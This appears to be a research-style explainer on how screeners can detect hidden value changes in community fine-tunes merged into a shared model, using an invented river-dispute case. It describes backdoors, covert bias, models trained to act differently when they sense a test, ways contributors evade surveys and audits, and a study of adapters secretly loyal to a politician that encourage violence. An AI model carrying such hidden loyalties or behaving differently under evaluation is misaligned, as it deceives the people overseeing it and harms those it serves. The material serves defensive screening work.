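# Detecting hidden value changes in fine-tuned models submitted for aggregation

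## How community fine-tunes are combined and how one can mislead

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire most of their knowledge in a long first stage of training on text, and much of their manner and values in a shorter second stage. The company that builds the model normally runs both stages, so it decides what the model favours, what it refuses and how it handles contested questions. Researchers have looked for ways to share that decision with other groups, such as countries, professions and faith communities. One proposal is for each community to train a copy of a shared model on its own values and submit it to an organiser, who combines all the copies into one model that everybody uses.

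The organiser of such a scheme has to decide which submissions to accept. This is hard because nobody can tell from the numbers that make up a trained model what it will recommend to a farmer or a voter. The organiser can question the model, compare it with the original, or look for known signs of tampering. But a dishonest contributor knows about these checks and may prepare a model that behaves as promised wherever anyone is likely to look. How well screening can catch such a model depends on what the contributor controls and what the organiser can see, and both depend on how the models are combined.

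### Base model, fine-tune, adapter, update

Every contributor starts from the same *base model*. Its behaviour depends on its weights, several billion numbers arranged in large tables, or matrices. Contributors each train the base model further on their own examples to produce a *fine-tune*. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tune's, number by number, gives the *update*, which is exactly what the extra training changed.

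An update to a whole model is bulky. For a model with 70 billion weights, Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026), in *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential*, put it at about 280 gigabytes per contributor each time the weights travel. Most schemes therefore use an *adapter*, a small set of added weights that holds the changes while the base weights stay fixed. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Take one matrix W of the base model, with d rows and m columns. The contributor leaves W alone and trains two thin matrices, A with d rows and r columns, and B with r rows and m columns, where r is a small number such as 8. The fine-tune then runs with

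W + AB

in place of W, and the product AB is the update to that matrix. If W has 4,096 rows and as many columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together hold 65,536. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFedLLM*, a software framework for joint training, worked with a base model of 6,738 million weights and adapters of 4.194 million, or 0.06 per cent.

### Combination as arithmetic

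*Aggregation* means combining several updates into one model. In its basic form it is a weighted sum:

combined model = base model + c₁ × update₁ + c₂ × update₂ + … + cₙ × updateₙ

*THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026), a technical report on small models for finance and Thai, gives the formula in this form, with coefficients c that add up to one, so the result is the weighted average of the fine-tunes themselves. The coefficients need not add up to one, and *ACLArena* (2026), which merges models with different skills, notes that dropping this condition lets the organiser amplify one update or damp another. The same paper explains that merging works because the fine-tunes share a starting point, which keeps their weights in one connected region, where an average of good models tends to be a usable model too.

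The organiser can set the coefficients equal or tune them for the best score on a validation test. In OpenFedLLM they follow the size of each contributor's dataset, and since the data stay private, the organiser has to trust the size each contributor reports. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the "greedy soup", in which the organiser adds a model to the average only if held-out performance improves. This is a kind of admission check, but it tests only performance, so it would miss a change in values that doesn't affect the test scores.

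Two features of the arithmetic matter for screening. The formula is linear in weights, and behaviour is not. A coefficient of 0.1 admits a tenth of an update, which may mean much more or much less than a tenth of the behaviour that came with it. The other complication comes from adapters. OpenFedLLM averages the small matrices A and B separately, and does not average their products. With two contributors at equal weight, the combined update is then

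¼ (A₁B₁ + A₁B₂ + A₂B₁ + A₂B₂)

and the two middle terms belong to neither contributor. A screener who has examined both adapters with care has still not examined those terms, and has to test the combined model to learn what they do.

Schemes also differ in how often contributors submit. In a one-off merge, each contributor submits one finished fine-tune, and the screener has some time to study it. In federated learning, the setting of OpenFedLLM, a server sends out the current model, contributors train it briefly on their own machines and return the weights, and the server averages the weights and starts the next round. Ye and colleagues ran 100 such rounds for value training. In this setting, the screener receives partial changes every round, and a dishonest contributor sees the combined model after each one.

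### What exists, and what does not

The best-known attempt to let the public shape a model's values combines people's opinions rather than models. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot through Polis, an online tool for large-scale deliberation. Participants wrote 1,127 statements, of which 275 passed moderation, and cast 38,252 votes.

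Huang and colleagues then scored each statement by "group-aware consensus". Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns, estimated the probability that a member of each group would agree with the statement, and multiplied the two probabilities. A statement with probabilities of 90 and 80 per cent would score 0.72, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723. The statements above the cut-off became a constitution, a written list of principles, and the team trained one model to follow it. A dishonest participant in this process can vote and submit a few statements, which moderators read, but cannot change the model's weights directly.

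The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which ran that exercise with the AI company Anthropic, later built a tool that lets any group write its own constitution. CIP's *Community Models* explains that, for each question, the tool consults the constitution, drafts an answer, evaluates the draft against the principles and revises it, all without retraining a model. Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian digital influencers and a group of people returning from long prison terms each completed a constitution and deployed a chatbot, though CIP found that they made limited use of it afterwards. The models in the *Community Model Library* are kept separate rather than merged. They include the models from these three groups, one for an interfaith group, several tests and one based on quotations from Werner Herzog.

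Averaging of value-trained weights enters with OpenFedLLM. Its method, FedDPO, joins federated learning to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a way of training on pairs of answers. Each contributor holds a list of instructions, each with one preferred and one dispreferred response. Training lowers the quantity

−log σ( β × [ log(π(p)/π₀(p)) − log(π(d)/π₀(d)) ] )

where π(p) and π(d) are the probabilities that the model in training assigns to the preferred and the dispreferred response, and π₀ marks the same probabilities under a fixed reference model. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β governs how far the model may drift from the reference. The quantity falls as the preferred response becomes likelier than it was under the reference and the dispreferred one less likely. Contributors train adapters on this objective and the server averages them. Any preference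 that fits into such pairs can enter the model this way, whether it is a taste for plain speech or a loyalty to one landowner.

The method changes values considerably for its size. Ye and colleagues started with a model without safety training and measured how often it refused harmful questions from a standard set. It refused 15.58 per cent at the outset, 31.35 per cent after one client had trained alone, and 39.04 per cent after joint training with plain averaging. However, the five clients were slices of public datasets, and no community took part. In the helpfulness experiment the data was split at random, so all five slices reflected much the same preferences. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about merging conflicting values, which Ye and colleagues list as an open problem. One remedy they suggest is to group like-minded contributors and train a model for each group.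 Later work is not much closer to real use. Jiang and colleagues tested their version on a model of about 16 million weights, with 120 preference pairs and five simulated clients, and present the result as proof of concept.

Some designs change what contributors submit. In *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026), groups send scores for the shared model's answers instead of weights, and the server gives more influence to groups that the model has so far served badly. The "groups" are predictors built from opinion surveys, one for each country or US demographic group. In *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (Jiang and Sarkar, 2026), each client keeps a private adapter, and only the model underneath is averaged. The adapter, which captures most of a client's particular preferences, therefore never reaches a screener or the other users.

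Real fine-tunes made by or for individual communities also exist. *Training AI to be Loyal* (Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath, 2025) presents Dobby, a model trained to hold to personal freedom, libertarian values and a favourable view of cryptocurrency. In *Fine-Tuning as Repair?*, Dal Molin and Rowe trained an 8-billion-weight model on data about gender bias that they had compiled with 65 participants. Institutions have also averaged the weights of real models. Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes a prototype in which the Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore laboratories exchange and average weights at every stage of training. They pool technical knowledge from data they cannot share, and their executives first signed a memorandum of understanding, which strangers with political differences would not have at the start.

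Collective Constitutional AI and Community Models do not combine models from several communities. FedDPO is designed to, but its published tests use simulated contributors. As of October 2026, no scheme in operation appears to merge models that several real communities have each trained to their own values. Mukamakuza and Kato describe something close, a "Participatory Cultural Alignment Network" built on federated learning, but only as a proposal. Evidence about cheating in such a scheme therefore has to come from simulations and from related problems, such as tampering with single models.

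### An invented case: ten communities and a river

In the following invented case, ten communities along a river each submit a LoRA adapter for a shared assistant. District offices will use the assistant to explain official letters, give advice and make a first attempt at settling quarrels. A small secretariat acts as the *screener*, deciding which adapters may enter the aggregation, and plans to give each adapter a coefficient of 0.1.

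One adapter comes from a hill community. The *declared change*, the change in values that the contributor says its fine-tune makes, is more respect for elders' decisions, more weight on customary law and more caution about outside lenders. The secretariat gives the fine-tune the questions from a recent survey of the community, and its answers closely match the members' answers. But when the fine-tune is asked to mediate a dispute over water, it favours a commercial estate upstream. Its proposed settlements leave the estate's intake untouched, and it describes the estate's claims as established and the neighbours' as requests. The survey had no questions about mediation or the estate.

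The hill community may not know about this. Somebody, perhaps a volunteer or a contractor, trained the adapter, and the members saw a demonstration. Even an honest trainer can produce such a model if somebody else has tampered with the training examples. Oh and colleagues describe a trade-off between openness, which means letting any member suggest training data, and security, which requires keeping out data that plant a backdoor. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which tampering with as little as 0.5 per cent of the instruction data significantly altered a model's behaviour. *Contributor* therefore means whoever submits the fine-tune, whether or not they corrupted it.

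### Backdoor, undeclared bias, exaggeration

The problem with the hill community's adapter depends on when the tilt appears. If the fine-tune is partial only when the prompt concerns a water dispute with the estate, the adapter contains a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only under a condition known to the attacker. This condition, called the *trigger*, is a fixed string of characters in much of the research on backdoors, but it can also be a topic or a kind of situation. A screener can't see a backdoor in ordinary conversation, though the change in behaviour can be stark once someone finds the trigger.

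Suppose instead that the fine-tune slightly favours large landholders in all its answers about water, land and credit. There is no trigger to find, and each answer taken alone looks like a defensible judgement. To detect the bias, the screener would need many comparable answers and some idea of how an unbiased model would have responded. Both the backdoor and the undeclared bias are cases of a *hidden value change* if someone built or chose them to evade checks. A bias that came unnoticed from an honest community's data may look the same from outside, and it does the same harm to the neighbours downstream.

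Or suppose the members do think upstream users deserve some priority, but the contributor submits an adapter that treats that priority as absolute, expecting that averaging it with nine other adapters will produce roughly what the members wanted. This is *strategic exaggeration*. The model has no hidden behaviour and does what its contributor declares, but the contributor has misreported the community's views. A rule like the one in APPA, which shifts influence towards badly served groups, may give a group another reason to exaggerate how far it is from the average.

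The hill community might also be honest but have unusual views. Perhaps its customary law gives the first claim to the water to whoever dug the first channel, and the estate's founders dug it. The contributor declares this rule, the members confirm it, and the adapter's answers reflect it. A screener who rejects the adapter excludes an honest community for its opinions, which defeats the purpose of asking communities.

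According to Jiang and colleagues, no existing method solves the problem of telling such a community from an attacker. In their example, a community genuinely distrusts medical institutions while an attacker injects medical misinformation, and the updates from the two may be statistically indistinguishable. Rules that guard an average against odd submissions (*Byzantine-robust aggregation*) rely on honest updates resembling one another, an assumption that fails in a scheme meant to collect different values.

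Their argument is strongest when the screener has only the updates, and weaker when there is something to compare them with. A screener can compare the values the members hold, the change the contributor declares and the behaviour of the fine-tune. For an honest but unusual community, these three agree, however much they differ from everybody else's. If the fine-tune has a backdoor or an undeclared bias, its behaviour differs from the declaration, and a sufficiently thorough examination of the model might reveal this. Examining the model can't reveal that a contributor has exaggerated the members' values, because the mismatch is between the declaration and the members. The screener needs evidence about the people, such as an independent survey. The declaration also has to be specific, because hardly any behaviour would contradict one that says only "local values".

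### Who controls what, and who sees what

Security researchers describe such problems with a *threat model*, a list of what the attacker can do and what the defender can see. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026), a paper on defences, gives a fairly strict one for adapters. Malicious contributors may upload any weights they like. They receive the combined model in each round, but cannot see the honest contributors' data. They try to maximise the aggregated model's average harm over a set of test prompts, while keeping the total distance between their adapter and the current shared one below a fixed bound, ε. The bound reflects that a contributor who expects the screener to measure the size of changes will keep them small. Because harm is measured in the combined model, an attack fails if averaging removes the planted behaviour, even if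 that behaviour was strong in the submitted adapter.

The screener's access varies more. According to *Safe-FedLLM* (2026), the server in practical federated training typically receives only LoRA updates, not raw data. Communities have good reasons to withhold the data. Jiang and colleagues point out that a clinician's rating of an answer may be tied to a patient's health record, and that a citizen's rating of political commentary reveals that citizen's politics.

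| Party | What it has | What this makes possible | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor | Training data | Choosing the examples from which the model learns | Works only through ordinary training |
| Contributor | Training process | Choosing the objective and the length of training | The result must still pass the screener's tests |
| Contributor | Final weights | Submitting any adapter, whether or not the stated data produced it | No view of other communities' private data |
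| Screener | Chat access | Survey questions and longer conversations | Covers only prompts that somebody thought to try |
| Screener | Weights of the fine-tune | Scans for triggers and study of the model's internal activity | The numbers come without an explanation |
| Screener | Base model | Separating what training changed from what was there before | Honest changes show up too |
| Screener | Training data | Reading the examples, or repeating the training | Often private, and the data on show may not be the data used |
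| Screener | Other submissions | Finding outliers and suspicious similarities | An unusual community is an outlier as well |

Even where a community grants access to the data, it would help less than one might expect. Ye and colleagues warn that an attacker's examples can be logically correct and look much like harmless ones, so they lack the usual signs of bad data. For example, a reviewer reading a hundred well-written settlements of water disputes one by one would find it hard to object to any of them if each was plausible and only slightly favored the estate.

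In the river case, the contributor controls the data, the training and the weights. The secretariat can chat with each fine-tune and has its weights, the base model and all ten adapters, but none of the training data. The secretariat should assume that the contributor knows what kinds of checks to expect, though not the exact questions. If the survey is public, the contributor also knows the questions, so a close match with the members' answers proves little.

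The secretariat's access to individual adapters is a design choice. Cryptographic secure aggregation lets a server compute the sum of the updates without revealing any single submission to it, which protects privacy but prevents checks on individual submissions. Ye and colleagues kept their framework compatible with secure aggregation, and Jiang and colleagues recommend it as a protection for the communities. An organiser who follows that advice can still test the combined model, but cannot tell which of the ten adapters introduced the estate's advantage.

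The number of dishonest submissions also matters. Oh and colleagues mention the Sybil attack, in which one party enrols under several names. If the estate were behind three of the ten "communities", its adapters would have a combined coefficient of 0.3, and comparing the submissions would show three similar adapters instead of one that might have stood out. Checking who the contributors are and whom they represent would address this more directly than any test of their models.

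## Testing values with survey questions

The secretariat in the river case tested the hill community's fine-tune by giving it a questionnaire that the members had already answered. This is a small version of a standard method. To find out whose values a language model reflects, researchers usually ask it questions from an opinion poll and compare its answers with those of a human group. The method is cheap, produces a number and needs little more than the ability to query the model.

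### From a poll to a score

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) assembled OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls of the US public. Because Pew also records who answered, they could calculate separate results for 60 groups, such as Democrats or people over 65. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) did the same across countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's international polls and 353 from the World Values Survey. The latest wave of that survey covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025).

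For each question, the researcher needs the percentage of the human group that chose each option and the equivalent percentages for the model. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so Santurkar and colleagues give the model the question with lettered options, read off the probabilities of A, B, C and so on, and rescale them to add up to one. They leave out the option to refuse and compare refusals separately. A screener with only chat access can instead ask the same question many times and count the answers.

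Then the two sets have to become one number. Santurkar and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability one would have to move, and how far along the scale, to turn one set into the other. For a question with N ordered options, let Pₖ be the share of the group that chose one of the first k options, and Qₖ the same share for the model. Then

distance = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + … + |Pₙ₋₁ − Qₙ₋₁|, with n = N

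similarity = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

and the score is the average similarity over all questions. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

Suppose the hill community's survey included the statement "A family should accept an elder's ruling even when it disagrees", with these results:

| | Agree strongly | Agree | Disagree | Disagree strongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Fine-tune | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
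| Base model | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

The running totals for the members are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and those for the fine-tune are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The distance is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.2, and the similarity is 1 − 0.2/3, or about 0.93. The base model's distance is 1.0 and its similarity is 0.67. On this question, the contributor's training had the declared effect.

Durmus and colleagues use another measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the options. If every member of a group agreed strongly, a model that always answered "agree" would score no better than one that always answered "disagree strongly". With either measure, the screener has to decide what counts as a good score, because human groups also differ from one another. Santurkar and colleagues found that, on most topics, the models of their day agreed with the US public about as well as Democrats and Republicans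 agree with each other on climate change.

### What the average leaves out

A score averaged over hundreds of questions says little about any one of them, and a backdoor may affect only a few. If a share p of the questions meets the trigger, and the similarity on those questions falls by d, the average falls by

p × d

If the change affects one question in a hundred and lowers the score on those questions by a large amount, d = 0.5, the overall score drops by 0.005, for example from 0.930 to 0.925. Even a complete reversal, with d = 1, would lower the overall score by only 0.01.

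Ordinary test settings can hide differences of that size. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) put 143 questions adapted from the World Values Survey to four small open models and measured the mean squared difference between their answers and human averages. Mistral's difference from the US public was 0.022 when it reasoned before answering and he drew its answers at random according to their probabilities. The difference was 0.188 when he instead took the most likely word at each step. The US and British publics differ by 0.009, and the widest gap between publics in his comparison, between Germans and Iranians, is 0.069.

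Separate scores for each kind of conduct are more sensitive than one overall score. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and looked for side effects on their general conduct. In a preliminary run over seven kinds of conduct, the overall score didn't change, but two of the seven, self-interest and acceptance of human oversight, shifted clearly. Kaplan then wrote new questions for these two, so that the final result would not rest on the data that had suggested it.

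This helps only with subjects the survey covers. In the formula, p is the share of survey questions on the affected subject, which may be very different from that subject's share of cases in real use. The hill community's survey had no questions on mediation or the estate, so p was zero and the score could not change. In the district offices, water disputes might be a tenth of the work.

### How many questions are enough

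The secretariat could drop the questionnaire and draw its questions at random from the kind of work the assistant will do. If the trigger occurs in a share p of that work, the chance that n independent questions all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a trigger occurs once in 1,000 cases, the chance that none of 1,000 survey questions contains it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If it occurs once in 10,000 cases, the chance is about 90 per cent. A single hit would show up as one odd answer among a thousand, which a reviewer may well put down to chance.

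The same formula gives a limit on what a clean result can prove. Suppose the screener asks n questions and sees no failure. To find the largest failure rate that would still produce such a clean run 5 per cent of the time, set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and take logarithms. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, and log 0.05 is close to −3, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 1,000 questions without a failure, the screener can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 0.3 per cent. If the offices ask the assistant 50,000 questions a year, there could still be up to 150 bad answers a year. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the screener needs 30,000 questions without a failure.

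Even these figures make screening look more effective than it is. The rule of three assumes that someone would recognise a failure on sight, which is unlikely when the model favours the estate only slightly. It also assumes that the questions are independent. Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of each of 30 questions, but he counts the 180 prompts as 30 in his statistics because answers to paraphrases of the same question tend to be similar. The rule gives a limit of 1.7 per cent for 180 questions and 10 per cent for 30.

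Some triggers never occur by accident. If the trigger is an unusual string of characters, p is practically zero in any sample of real work, so the screener would see a clean run even if the model had a backdoor. The rule of three then puts an upper bound only on how often innocent users will trigger the backdoor by accident, which doesn't constrain an attacker who can type the string whenever it is useful.

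### Survey answers and other behaviour

The calculations so far depend on each answer accurately reflecting the model's values, but the evidence that it does is weak. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) gave models from four families the same questions in many forms, changing the wording, the layout, the labels or the order of the options. They measured how often a model gave its most common answer. The average was 0.849 on factual questions and 0.787 on questions about values and opinions. When only the order of the options changed, it was 0.485 for facts and 0.328 for values. The 2025 review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* cites a 2024 study which found that answers to political surveys could become statistically random after a correction for the position of the options. The review concludes that this makes comparisons with demographic groups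 highly problematic.

A model's answers also depend on who it is told to be or to answer for. Durmus and colleagues asked a model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, and it chose "morally unacceptable" 0.8 per cent of the time. When they asked how someone from Russia would respond, the figure was 73.9 per cent, though only about 31 per cent of Russians gave that answer. *Revealing Fine-Grained Values and Opinions in Large Language Models* (2024) tested six models on the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, using 420 variations of persona and style. The personas shifted the results significantly, and they widened the gap between multiple-choice and free-text answers in some cases and narrowed it in others.

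The screener can easily manage some of this instability by varying the wording and the order of options, giving the base model the same versions, and reporting the spread along with the average. Kaplan adds a *null test*, in which the screener compares two samples of answers from one unchanged model. Any difference between them is noise, and a difference between a fine-tune and its declaration has to exceed that noise. Without this step the false positive rate could be high, since an honest fine-tune might fail only because of the order of the options. These precautions make the results more stable, but the test still measures only survey answers.

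Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, show how much such a reading can miss. They study what they call covert political bias, where a model takes no open position but treats the two sides differently, for instance by hedging every criticism of one and stating criticisms of the other flatly. To detect this, they drew up 50 pairs of counterparts from US and Western politics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, and made the same requests about both, such as arguing that each was good and then that each was bad. Four such judgements and five ways of phrasing the request gave 1,000 pairs of prompts. Another model, GPT-5.5, graded each pair of answers for even-handed framing, using a list of 38 rhetorical techniques as a guide. It also graded each answer separately for how fully it followed the prompt.

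Phan and colleagues also measured overt positions. They made the models choose between US policy proposals and placed them on an axis with Bernie Sanders at −11.4 and Ted Cruz at +10.6. The two kinds of measurement come apart:

| Model | Overt position | Even framing | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | −8.1 | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | −8.0 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −5.0 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
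| Qwen3-14B after consistency training | −5.0 | 61.5% | 95.1% |

Judged by the forced choices alone, the first two models look nearly identical, and so do the last two. The comparison is rough, because a position on one axis summarises many choices, and two models can reach the same position through different choices. GPT-5.5 also graded its own answers, though Phan and colleagues report that other judges ranked the models in the same order. Still, the gap between 39.3 and 61.5 per cent is large for two models with the same overt position.

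A screener can use the same paired-prompt method. For example, the secretariat could submit one water dispute twice, swapping the roles of the estate and a farmers' cooperative, and compare the settlements. This would quickly expose the hill community's adapter, but only if someone thinks to include the estate. Some asymmetries are legitimate. The community declared more respect for elders and more caution about outside lenders, so an honest fine-tune should treat an elder and a lender differently. The screener therefore has to check each asymmetry against the declaration. Phan and colleagues' score gives higher marks for symmetry in every case, so it would penalise the community's model for reflecting the values it declared.

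A bias can affect a model's decisions without appearing in the reasoning that models often write before answering, so a screener who reads only that reasoning could miss it. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for such biases in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They gave seven models three tasks: choosing candidates for interviews, approving loans and admitting students. A language model read 30 sample cases from each task and proposed attributes that might sway a decision. The researchers then produced two versions of each case, one with the attribute and one without, and counted how often the decision changed in each direction. They reported a bias if the imbalance was statistically significant and the models cited the attribute in their reasoning for no more than 30 per cent of the changed decisions.

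Arcuschin and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher, across 2,500 applications, when a sentence gave the applicant a minority religion. The model cited religion in its reasoning for 12.4 per cent of the decisions that changed. In the paper's example, it treats the same debts as an insurmountable concern in one version of the application and as outweighed by good credit in the other. The unmentioned effects they found ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points, and nobody had planted them. To check their method, they also instructed a model to apply a secret bias and keep it out of its reasoning, and the method detected 34 of 40 such cases.

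This is the best evidence in this group that a screener can find a tilt without a trigger, but establishing an effect of a few points takes hundreds or thousands of paired cases. Each attribute added to the list means stronger evidence is needed for all of them, because the statistics have to allow for the false alarms that extra tests produce. The secret biases came from instructions, not training, and may have been easier to find than biases a contributor had carefully trained into a model. The method also tests only the attributes that someone, or some model, proposes, so if the estate doesn't appear in the 30 sample cases, it will probably never get on the list.

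### Questions the contributor has seen

The large surveys have few questions, and those questions are public. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 36-question short version of WorldValuesBench, a test drawn from the World Values Survey. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) uses 101 questions, and GlobalOpinionQA includes a total of 353 from the World Values Survey. A contributor can easily train a model on all of them. Phan and colleagues cite earlier work in which light fine-tuning could move a model to any chosen position on the political spectrum. Santurkar and colleagues warned from the start that developers should not optimise indiscriminately for their questions.

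An honest contributor might also train on the survey questions. The members' survey answers are the most obvious record of their values, and a volunteer with a small budget could reasonably start there. The fine-tuned model would then score well on the survey but might reflect little of the community's outlook when responding to a quarrel over water. Libovický cites a 2025 finding that training on World Values Survey data can make models more culturally alike and damage their factual knowledge.

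Paraphrasing the questions is an easy precaution, but it catches only a model that has learned the exact wording. In Kamal and colleagues' tests, models kept their answers to value questions in 88.8 per cent of paraphrases, so a fine-tune that has learned the right answers will probably still give them when the questions are reworded. New questions that the screener keeps secret are better, but they have no human answers until somebody polls the members again, and each round of screening risks revealing the questions.

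Libovický's work suggests another check, comparing how answers correlate in people and in models, but screening fine-tunes this way would reject honest contributors. In a given society, for example, people who want a larger public role for religion may also tend to hold certain views about the family. Libovický measured how far apart these correlation patterns were. The distances between human populations ran from 0.64 to 0.95, while Mistral's distance from the US public was 1.62 in the setting where its average answers came closest to theirs. A fine-tune that has merely learned a list of answers might well show a similar mismatch, but the models in his study showed one without having learned such a list.

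### When the test itself is the trigger

A model may be able to recognize survey questions even when they are newly written. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of model conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which records came from tests. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test receives a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best.

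Li and colleagues measured an ability but leave open whether models act on it, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it studied differs between test prompts and real ones. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. But Kaplan found that his most test-like questions showed no less drift than the rest, and he cites a study in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as before. A model's failure to mention a test is weak evidence either way. According to Li and colleagues, models that don't write out their reasoning mention a test less than 1 per cent of the time, but they don't obviously behave as though unaware of it.

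Most of this research is about whether a model has come to behave differently under test without being trained to. In a scheme with dishonest contributors, somebody may have trained it to do so. Kaplan cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers deliberately produced a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. A multiple-choice question about elders looks nothing like a farmer's letter about a blocked channel, so the format alone could trigger the switch. The fine-tune would then show its declared values on anything that resembles a survey and its hidden ones everywhere else. The earlier arithmetic doesn't protect against this, because the hidden behaviour might appear in nearly all real use and in none of the test questions, in which case even a million clean answers would be no evidence against it.

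Such conditions can also arise unintentionally. One of Kaplan's two models, Qwen3.5-9B, can answer with or without reasoning first. With reasoning on, its answers showed no sign of the harmful medical training until nine-tenths of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, answers from the same weights drifted steadily as the harmful share grew. Since an office may well switch reasoning off to save money, the secretariat should test both settings. Kaplan also cites a study in which safety training on chat-style prompts made a model look well behaved in chat tests, though it still misbehaved when acting as an agent.

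The secretariat could instead take old letters and disputes from the district offices, change the names and have each fine-tune handle them as it would in service. Such prompts are harder for a model to recognise as a test, and they cover mediation, where the hill community's adapter does its harm. But they are less convenient than a survey, because no poll records how the members would have settled each dispute. Somebody has to judge the settlements, and judging them fairly requires knowledge of the community's customary law. Old files also contain only disputes that have already happened. To test other cases and follow up odd answers, a screener needs to hold a conversation with the model. This is slow work for people, and developers have begun to hand it to automated auditing agents.

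## Auditing behaviour through conversation

To audit a fine-tune through conversation, the auditor needs only a working copy from the contributor. But the auditor has to steer the conversation to the right subject, and the published tests suggest that most audits fail at this step.

### Ways to question a model

The simplest method is to ask the model whom it favours. A denial proves little, since a model with no hidden loyalty and one that conceals its loyalty well would both give the same answer. An admission isn't proof either, because models often respond to leading questions by describing secret objectives that nobody trained into them.

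Other methods exploit the way language models work by continuing text. In *prefilling*, the auditor writes the first few words of the model's reply, such as "In a water dispute, the side I favour is", and the model continues from there. A model that has learned to deny a bias may not have learned to finish that sentence without revealing the bias. In one variant, the auditor places the opening words in what looks like the model's private notes.

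The auditor can also make the model write the user's messages. Chat models learn from transcripts that contain both sides, so a model asked for the next user message tends to produce something like the messages in its training data. If somebody trained the hill community's adapter on hundreds of quarrels with an estate, the model may produce another one. The auditor can also drop the chat format and give the model plain text to continue, which may avoid habits it learned for the assistant role.

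All these methods except plain questions require control over the exact text the model receives. The secretariat has this control because it runs the fine-tunes itself, but a screener with only a chat window usually doesn't.

### Automated auditors

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool that uses language models to hold and score such conversations. A person writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to try. An auditor model turns it into a conversation with the model under test, and a separate judge model then scores the transcript.

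According to Anthropic, the auditor can send messages, set the target's instructions, invent tools and the results they return, prefill replies, and roll the conversation back to an earlier point to try another approach. The judge scores each transcript on 36 default dimensions, such as deception of the user. It picks out quotations before writing its summary, which made it less likely to invent details. Users can add dimensions, so the secretariat could have every transcript scored for favouritism towards large landholders.

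Anthropic warns that absolute scores are rarely useful because they depend on the mix of seeds, though comparisons between models are generally informative. It also found that current models are not very good at inventing audit strategies, and that Petri works best with specific, concrete instructions. Petri is therefore better for testing a suspicion than for forming one, and the secretariat would have to write something like "Act as a farmer whose channel has run dry since the estate upstream widened its intake, and ask for a fair settlement".

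Later versions of Petri address the problem that models can often tell when they are being tested. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make conversations more realistic, along with 70 new scenarios. Anthropic describes an add-on for the third version, called Dish, that runs tests with the instructions and surrounding software the model has in real use. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* comes with more than 170 seeds, but a general library is unlikely to include a dispute over a particular river.

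### A test with a hidden political loyalty

Lamerton and Roger (2026) ran the closest published test of this problem in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained LoRA adapters for the 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of the open model Qwen-2.5-Instruct, making each fine-tune secretly loyal to one politician. When a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the model encouraged the user, even towards violence. In other conversations it behaved like a normal assistant and refused such requests.

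Lamerton and Roger tested for the loyalty in conversations written by a model that wrote none of the training data. The loyalty appeared in 70.0, 69.5 and 70.0 per cent of the conversations that met the trigger, in order of model size. The models behaved normally in 97.5 to 98.5 per cent of conversations where the user expressed no extreme views, and in 99 to 100 per cent of those where the user supported a different politician. On ordinary chats, their word-by-word predictions hardly differed from the base model's.

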